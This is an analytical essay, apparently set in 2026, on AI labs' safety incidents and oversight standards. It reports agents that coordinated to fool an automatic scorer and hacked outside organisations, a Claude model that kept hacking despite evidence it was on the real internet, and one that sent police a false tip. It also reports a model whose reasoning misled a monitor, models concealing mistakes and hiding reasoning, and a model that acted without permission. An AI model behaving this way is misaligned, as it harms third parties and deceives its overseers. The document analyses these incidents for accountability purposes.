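OpenAI invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The researchers identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The usual explanation of the attack, which OpenAI had given in July, was that the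 agents were looking for answers to the test. The researchers found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The investigation was independent but narrow. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the team took no payment from OpenAI and that their agreement covered the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's own investigation. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings and missing monitors, which matter most in judging whether the company was careful enough. OpenAI says advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding.

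OpenAI's admissions are more credible because they are embarrassing. But the Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, so some of the details might have come out anyway. Forlini points out that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents. That is a pity, because the instructions may have affected how the agents behaved, as Anthropic concluded about its own tests.

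### What Anthropic found when it searched

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. By 24 July the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

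Irregular, an outside evaluator, had built the tests. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, and nobody noticed for months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on the test environment's settings as its only layer of protection. For most evaluations, it had checked only a sample of the records, and only afterwards.

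The break-ins happened despite considerable effort on security. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it repaired them. The company says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that omission was important. Most of the reassigned teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, so the engineers Anthropic moved in November may not stay in safety work for long either.

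Anthropic's first explanation was too generous to its models. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the incident and made that evidence clearer, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

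This is more worrying than the faulty settings, which are easy to correct. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Another monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

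The first search had also missed an incident. In August, while gathering records for METR to review, Anthropic found test runs it had overlooked, including a break-in from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as severe. Its agreement with METR gives the investigators an initial eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Those terms are much broader than the ones OpenAI set for its investigation.

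A later search of tests in which Claude was allowed to use the internet found mostly minor misbehaviour. On 18 July, for example, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police website marked as spam. Anthropic told the police on 8 October and the public the next day, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). Anthropic also decided to cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards worked.

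### Who told the public

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Meta had disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Irregular, which was running the tests in both cases, said that Meta's incident involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had described a week earlier, so not every break-in is separate evidence about the company whose model was involved.

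In the Australian incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the incident public on 24 September after a phone call with Altman, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI's reply, that its models "took actions we did not intend", did not address the delay.

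| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face's announcement, then OpenAI's investigation |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | Preparing records for METR |
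| Meta: one company | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Meta's own announcement |
| Google: three companies | May | Unclear | 18 September | A newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |

The time a company takes to notice an incident reflects its safety practice, and the time it then takes to tell the public reflects its openness. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its first three incidents, and then six days to publish all three. Google's total delay was about four months, but we don't know how much of that passed before Google noticed. If it knew in May, its monitoring worked but it kept quiet for a long time. If it only found out in September, its monitoring was poor, though it may have been open enough.

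Google had a reason to check by 30 July, when Anthropic named Irregular and urged other developers to review their tests. Seven weeks later, the public still didn't know about the break-ins. Google may have found them quickly and told the three companies privately, which would probably have mattered more to those companies than a press release. That would have been a reasonable way to treat the victims, but nobody else would have learned that Google's safeguards had failed.

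Most of the incidents in the table happened before Hugging Face's announcement, and none became public until after it. They might have come out anyway. OpenAI's own security alert on 19 July started the investigation that identified its agents, so it might have found the break-in without Hugging Face's help. But one company's openness seems to have made it harder for the others to keep quiet. Anthropic says it began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and Google confirmed its incident only when a newspaper asked.

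Outside researchers have found further cases. On 25 September, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the US Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with American government websites. Three days later, Transluce reported failed attempts to hack a Canadian government site in May and June, but it could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

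Journalists have also revealed gaps in testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute. A month earlier, the institute had reported a serious incident during its tests of Mythos 5.

### OpenAI's six further incidents

In mid-September OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months. Scripps News reports that OpenAI's models had concealed mistakes, made up a citation, sought credentials without permission, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments that the company meant to keep apart. OpenAI also published a plan for tracking, investigating and reporting such incidents.

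Reports of small incidents can reveal a problem before it does much harm. A model that looks for credentials without permission may have hurt nobody, but the Hugging Face attack involved similar behaviour. Regular reports would also tell the public about cases that victims and journalists don't happen to discover.

The problem is that OpenAI chooses what to include. Scripps News' list doesn't mention a break-in at a government site, although the Medicare incident had happened within the same six months and became public about a week later. OpenAI may not have known about it yet, or may have wanted to speak to the Australian government first.

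A company could reduce this doubt by announcing in advance which incidents it will report, and how soon. A quarter with no reports would then be some evidence that nothing serious had happened, provided the company had looked for incidents. Anthropic has promised a regular process of this kind, with clear criteria. Companies probably have many incidents to report, since METR had already documented dozens of others across the major AI companies by July, according to The Decoder.

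### What an incident can prove

An incident shows that a company's safeguards failed at least once, but not how many people worked on them or how much they cost. An incident can happen because a large safety team overlooked an internet connection, and a company with almost no safety staff can avoid incidents by luck.

Counting incidents is also a poor way to compare companies. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents a year. One searches all its records, finds 18 and publishes them. The other checks a tenth of its records, finds two and publishes both. The more careful company then appears nine times as dangerous. People could compare the two fairly only if they knew how much each had searched, as they do for Anthropic's first review, which found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

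Many of these incidents also took place during safety work, when companies were testing their models for dangerous abilities. A company that never tests for hacking ability can't have a break-in during such a test. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral don't seem to have reported such tests for their flagship models, so it would be unfair to praise them for avoiding this kind of accident. Their models may also have been less capable of causing one.

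This defence has limits. A laboratory that studies viruses to make vaccines is still responsible for keeping them inside the building, and an AI company that removes a model's safeguards for a test has a similar duty. Some of the misbehaviour also began outside tests. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another during training in May.

Incidents are better evidence of inadequate practice when a company could easily have prevented them. Anthropic says that it could have verified beforehand that its tests had no internet access, and that clear instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude from going online. Neither precaution required a scientific breakthrough or a much larger safety team. OpenAI's failure to act on the warnings of May and June was also easy to avoid, although the monitoring it has since added takes a lot of computing power. The persistence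 of Mythos 5 does not show that Anthropic neglected the problem, because nobody yet knows a reliable way to train that behaviour out of a model.

### The right to warn

Some people at OpenAI knew about its agents' messages weeks before the company's leaders understood them and months before the public heard of them. Employees who are free to speak are therefore a valuable source on what goes wrong inside AI companies.

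In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had substantial private information about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered limited help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

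The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticising them over risks. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

The request about criticism arose because journalists had revealed in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company dropped the terms. An employee with much of her savings in OpenAI shares might still have kept quiet, so the lack of public complaints from former staff before that change was poor evidence that they had nothing to complain about.

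### Two resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, writing in a public letter that "the world is in peril". He also suggested that it was difficult to ensure that an organisation's principles guided its actions, as Scripps News reported. Sharma was in a good position to know how Anthropic made decisions about safeguards, but his complaint was too general to check without knowing which decisions he had in mind. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, mainly over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which is a concern about the product rather than severe risks.

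Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. An AI researcher may know more than most people about how models behave, but his warning depends on many questions he couldn't settle by working at Anthropic.

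We can't learn much from either resignation about how much effort Anthropic puts into safety. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 was more informative about OpenAI's effort, because he made a specific complaint that other people could back up.

People who resign in public are also not a representative sample of employees. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff, 20 of whom think it is reckless. Within a year, half of those 20 leave, along with a tenth of the other 180. Ten of the 28 people who left, or 36 per cent, think the company is reckless, compared with 10 per cent of the original staff. If only those ten publish letters, every letter will be critical, even though most of the people who left did not think the company was reckless.

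The people who stay are not a representative sample either. In the same example, only ten of the remaining 172, or about 6 per cent, think the company is reckless. Those who stay may also have shares to protect and colleagues they like. So neither a company's contented workforce nor the few letters its critics cite is enough to judge the whole company. Employees who stay do sometimes speak out. Anthropic said in August that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development.

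### What staff said in November

The most recent account from inside the companies, Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and didn't depend on people who had resigned. It reported that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was growing dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

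The sources' main technical worries were that reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat for rewards and get around restrictions, and that advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people who monitor them. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* quotes one researcher's warning that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

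Two dozen people would be less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's staff alone, and those who agree to talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. The report is therefore weak evidence of how many employees share these fears. It is better evidence that the problems exist, because a few well-placed witnesses can be enough to establish, for example, that a model gave a false explanation of its reasoning, even if 5,000 other employees never saw it happen.

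Earlier disclosures by the companies support both worries. OpenAI found that its training may have reinforced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on some models' private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. These disclosures make the anonymous claims easier to believe, but they don't confirm what the sources said about the newest unreleased models.

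An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic may slow down or withhold releases even when this is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company seems to have denied that the technical problems exist. Both had recently held back work on a new model, which suggests they are serious about being willing to slow down.

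Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic was certainly under great financial pressure, since it had gone public on 19 November, five days before the Axios report, and raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But the employees' fear is not evidence that executives have put profit first. To support the charge, an employee would need to describe a particular decision, such as a release that went ahead after the safety team had objected. An outside investigator could then ask the other people involved, including some who did not want to resign or talk to a reporter.

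## How much safety work would be adequate

The employees who spoke to Axios in November wanted more caution, but how much more depends on what they would consider enough. People in this dispute use at least four standards. Some want companies to spend a fixed share of their budget on safety. Others want companies to show that each system is safe enough, want safety to advance as fast as capability, or ask only that companies keep their promises. Anthropic is a good test case for all four because it has published more of the relevant figures than its rivals.

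### A third of the research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that companies were putting far more into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and that the two should receive comparable funding.

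That reasoning supports a large share, but not a third in particular. A third would give safety half as much as everything else gets, which is roughly comparable, but a quarter or two-fifths would be roughly comparable too. Nobody has worked out how much research it would take to control a very capable system, so nobody can say that a third would be enough. The number makes more sense as a minimum that is easy to remember and that no company would reach by accident.

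Anthropic probably spends well under a third of its research budget on safety. Safety received about 6 per cent of the company's research computing power in one week of July 2026. If computing power takes four-fifths of the research budget and salaries take the rest, safety would receive only about 25 per cent of the budget even if every researcher worked on it. Anthropic counted conservatively, and its staff transfers in November may have raised the share, but safety would need more than five times as much computing power to reach a third of the total.

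An auditor can fairly easily check a fixed share once everyone agrees on what counts as safety work. Without that agreement, a company could get much closer to a third by relabelling other work as safety work. The share also doesn't depend on what a company is building, so a developer of weak chatbots would owe the same proportion as one whose models can break into other companies' computers.

### A demonstration that the system is safe enough

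A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The developer can't pass just by listing the tests it ran or the money it spent.

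A safety case consists of a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Buhl and colleagues illustrate these with an AI model that is open to anyone with a free account. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who can use it. The objective is that the chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more stays below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model is incapable of causing such harm, and breaks this claim down into specific abilities that the model must lack. The evidence includes test results, reports from outsiders who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much tools could improve it. The case allows for about a year of such improvement, after which the developer has to write a new one.

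The argument from inability works only while models lack dangerous abilities, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards would hold, or that the model would not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably. Two years later, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not "yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

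Testing alone isn't enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts, a company would need about three million independent trials without a failure. Companies can try to reduce the testing needed by combining safeguards. If a sandbox and a monitor each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are unrelated, both fail on the same attempt once in a million. But if a tenth of the attempts that get past the sandbox also get past the monitor, both fail once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Related failures are a realistic worry, given that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors.

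OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, comes close to endorsing this standard. The company wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and hoped that such documents would eventually amount to full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". The requirement is weaker than the title suggests, because a document can be thorough without showing that a model is safe enough. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's internal use or release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

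Some of the procedure looks strong. Bu reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a second staff member writes a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought that full use of the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

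Anthropic doesn't clearly meet this standard either. It has published its reasons for thinking its current models pose little alignment risk, but Amodei wrote in September that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside such models. In November he wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei hadn't explained why he believed this, and asked for a much better safety case.

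David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, wants AI companies to have the layers of backup that protect nuclear plants and busy airports (The News, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). Some people think it is too early to demand so much rigour. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that mature risk management could easily take decades to develop, so companies should adopt rough rules now and keep revising them. This approach works when mistakes are small enough to learn from. It seems right for choosing which tests to run, but isolating a model that is good at hacking seems to need the layers of backup Robinson wants.

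### Keeping pace with capability

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic often compare safety with capability instead. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead". Amodei wrote in September that developers should slow down so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

Safety work at Anthropic is having a harder time keeping up with the company's models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). No comparable measure exists for safety, so we can't check whether the pace of progress there has also doubled. But Amodei would have little reason to ask for more time if he thought safety was keeping up.

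The safety work a company must do to keep harm from growing depends on how people use its models. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and the number of actions the company's agents take doubles each year. A year later, the monitor must miss only one in 2,000 to keep the number of missed actions steady. If more capable agents also do twice as much damage with each missed action, it must miss only one in 4,000 to keep the damage steady. Even steady damage may be too much, so a company that began with poor safeguards could meet these targets for years without becoming safe.

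Amodei wants a law that would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he doesn't propose values for the thresholds. Until somebody sets them, a company can claim its safety has improved enough, almost whatever it does.

### A company's own promises

We could ask only that companies keep their promises. This standard doesn't depend on any view about how dangerous AI is, and journalists can often check whether a company meets it. But a company can pass by promising little. Anthropic can keep its word on pausing more easily now that it promises only to consider a pause. Its newer measures hardly bind it, because Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026)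 noted that in September, the only thing Anthropic committed to do alone was to let outsiders watch.

The same action can also keep one promise and break another. In September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors and said this met its commitments under a White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz found that claim plausible but argued that the access fell short of Altman's pledge.

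### How the verdicts diverge

The table gives rough verdicts on Anthropic, DeepSeek at the time of its v3.2 model in December 2025, and Cedar, the invented company whose only method for training honest models fails. Suppose Cedar now raises safety's share of its research budget to a third.

| | A third of the budget | Shown to be safe enough | Keeping pace | Own promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably not | Not clearly | Probably not | Largely, but they are weaker than before |
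| DeepSeek | Probably not | Probably safe, but not shown | Unknown | Few to keep |
| Cedar | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the system card for v3.2, but said the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. If so, the public was safe from it even though DeepSeek had apparently made very little effort. DeepSeek could probably have shown that the model wasn't dangerous with little work, by testing its abilities in biology and hacking. It would also have needed to account for how users might later improve the model, because it had released the weights.

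Cedar spends far more on safety than DeepSeek but is far more dangerous, and spending still more on the method that doesn't work would not make it safer. Critics who judge companies by their safety budgets would therefore complain more about DeepSeek, the less dangerous company.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, less than a month after launching the model's predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the new model had become worse in two ways, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes. It was less honest with users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

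A defender of OpenAI could say that its safeguards worked. Its staff found the fault before the public used the model, and its leaders gave up a release. A drug company that abandons a drug after poor trial results isn't negligent, and we would worry more if it never abandoned one.

A critic could reply that OpenAI's training had produced a more deceptive model only two months after the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI could detect the problem but evidently hadn't known how to prevent it, or hadn't tried hard enough. Both may be right, since the defender is talking about OpenAI's tests and the critic about its training. We also can't tell from one success how often the tests fail, because OpenAI would have made the same announcement whether they catch half of all badly behaved models or nearly all.

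OpenAI's decision to hold the model back may not show much about how it would treat a model that customers liked. Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. People don't want an assistant that lies about what it has done, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to release it. The company also lost less than it might have, because it hopes to train later models from the same base.

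There is more direct evidence that OpenAI did too little before July. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees warned top executives by email, months before the company's agents attacked other organisations, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives ignored them, apparently to meet release deadlines. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. But it has since introduced much broader monitoring of its tests, so it could probably have done more at the time.

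### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to protect the weights better and improve alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. No bad test result prompted the announcement, and smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted its own use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

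Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is much less substantial compared with what he thinks safety needs. In September he hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for work on alignment, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. Gaining one year would take about nine such delays. If Anthropic lost six weeks of progress this year but worked at twice its old speed for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks.

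As with Astra, people can read the delay as proof that Anthropic takes safety seriously or as an admission that it had done too little. According to Mathur, the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That is a lot of useful work, but many of those flaws were presumably there while Anthropic was training earlier models. Amodei says companies across the industry are using AI to find flaws on this scale. If he is right, Anthropic wasn't unusually careless, but the whole industry was less secure than it thought.

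The change may also outlast the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dozens of technical staff Anthropic had already moved to safety and security will stay there indefinitely.

Some critics doubt that the delay means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. It also points out that Anthropic's prospectus had told investors on 26 October about a delay of more than a month. That disclosure makes the delay more credible, since a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, but it also means the delay was not new when Amodei announced it. Anthropic also kept launching products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

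The newsletter makes a similar complaint about another Anthropic experiment, in which the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Other critics accept that the delay is real but think it is far too small. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day it went public, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Mowshowitz called even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".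 People who think nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe will consider any fixed number of weeks too few.

### The case that present effort is enough

Some people don't think the companies should do more. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's fears were sincere but explained the view behind the accusation. On this view, AI is improving gradually in a competitive market and still makes basic mistakes, so people will have to supervise it for most tasks. There would then be plenty of time to fix problems as they appear, and spending a third of the budget on safety would be a waste.

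This argument was more persuasive before agents broke into several companies without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic noticing at the time. An agent can do harm without being reliable, and people can't supervise it if they aren't watching. The damage was still very small compared with what critics fear, so the break-ins don't prove that such catastrophes are likely.

But the risk doesn't have to be likely to matter. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI causes human extinction at around 50 per cent. Even if he is far too pessimistic and the chance is one in 1,000, the expected death toll is about eight million, which would justify a great deal of safety work, provided the work reduced the risk.

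Another argument is that the market already rewards safety. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice. Anthropic's shares also rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced the delay, but this is weak evidence because a major index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

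This is partly true, as the Astra decision shows, but customers mostly pay for protection from harm to themselves. Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI's customers were no worse off when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The market is also a poor guide to dangers that haven't yet caused harm, because a company can profit for years from taking a small risk of disaster. Amodei himself accepts that competition can drive a race to the bottom, and says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution.

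The strongest objection to doing much more safety work is that it would let less careful rivals take the lead. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Transformer wrote that DeepSeek's apparent negligence gave American companies an excuse to cut corners.

We can roughly estimate how much a large increase in safety work would slow an AI company. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research computing power from 6 per cent to a third, the amount left for capabilities would fall by 29 per cent. If progress slowed in proportion, the company would lose about three and a half months of progress a year. It could lose a lead of a few months over its American rivals within about a year, and a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese developers in roughly two to three years.

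This probably overstates the disadvantage, because the last few experiments a company runs are usually less valuable than the first, and some safety research also makes models more useful. But the company would still be at some disadvantage. A law that applied to every American developer would remove the disadvantage against American competitors but not against Chinese ones, which is partly why Amodei also wants to keep China from getting advanced chips.

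## Disclosure laws and outside verification

Frontier developers can keep the size of their safety teams private, but the law now requires them to disclose other safety information, some to the public and some only to a regulator.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

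Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports, so a journalist can't request them.

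New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law, but it allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and has higher fines for repeat offences. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on confidential disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, requires a safety framework and a report on each model. Signatories send both to the AI Office, but the public may see only summaries.

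| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the public | Framework; report on each model | Framework; report on each model | Summaries, where necessary |
| For officials | Incidents; risks of internal use | Incidents; risks of internal use | Full framework and model reports; incidents; technical documents |
| Safety staff or spending | Not required | Not required | Adequate resources required, but no published figures |
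| Computing power | Not required | Not required | Total used to train a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these three regimes makes a company publish how many people work on safety or how much it spends on that work. The European Code comes closest, because signatories must give the people responsible for severe risks enough staff, money and computing power, but it sets no minimum. The Act requires a total for the computing power used in training, but this doesn't help much, since each total covers one model and doesn't show how much computing power went to safety.

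Legislators sensibly concentrated on policies, tests and incidents, which are closer to the harm they want to prevent. If a state could learn only one thing about OpenAI, it should choose to learn about a break-in over the number of alignment researchers. But it could ask for both, and OpenAI could easily provide the number of researchers.

### How the rules have worked so far

Under SB 53, each company writes the framework that the state enforces, so a company can benefit from its own vague wording, which it shouldn't be able to do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

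A company can also write one document for the state and another for itself. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 as well as its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will make a different submission "for real" if necessary. A more innocent explanation is that any careful lawyer would have a company promise less in a document it can be fined for violating. Even so, the more ambitious promises remain voluntary, because the state enforces only the more cautious ones.

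The definition of an incident is narrow too. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, but it could still count if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the way they did so showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the test wasn't designed to bring out such deception. Lawyers could dispute each of those conditions, so California may not have required OpenAI to report the most alarming incident of 2026.

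Outsiders can't easily find out how many reports companies have filed. The Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries from January 2027, but it has to combine the reports and leave out identifying details. If it announces that it received five reports, outsiders won't know whether one company filed all five.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, and requested information from developers that month. It can fine a company for giving an incomplete or misleading answer, so such a request could produce a more reliable staff count than Olson got by asking, though the Commission wouldn't have to publish the count.

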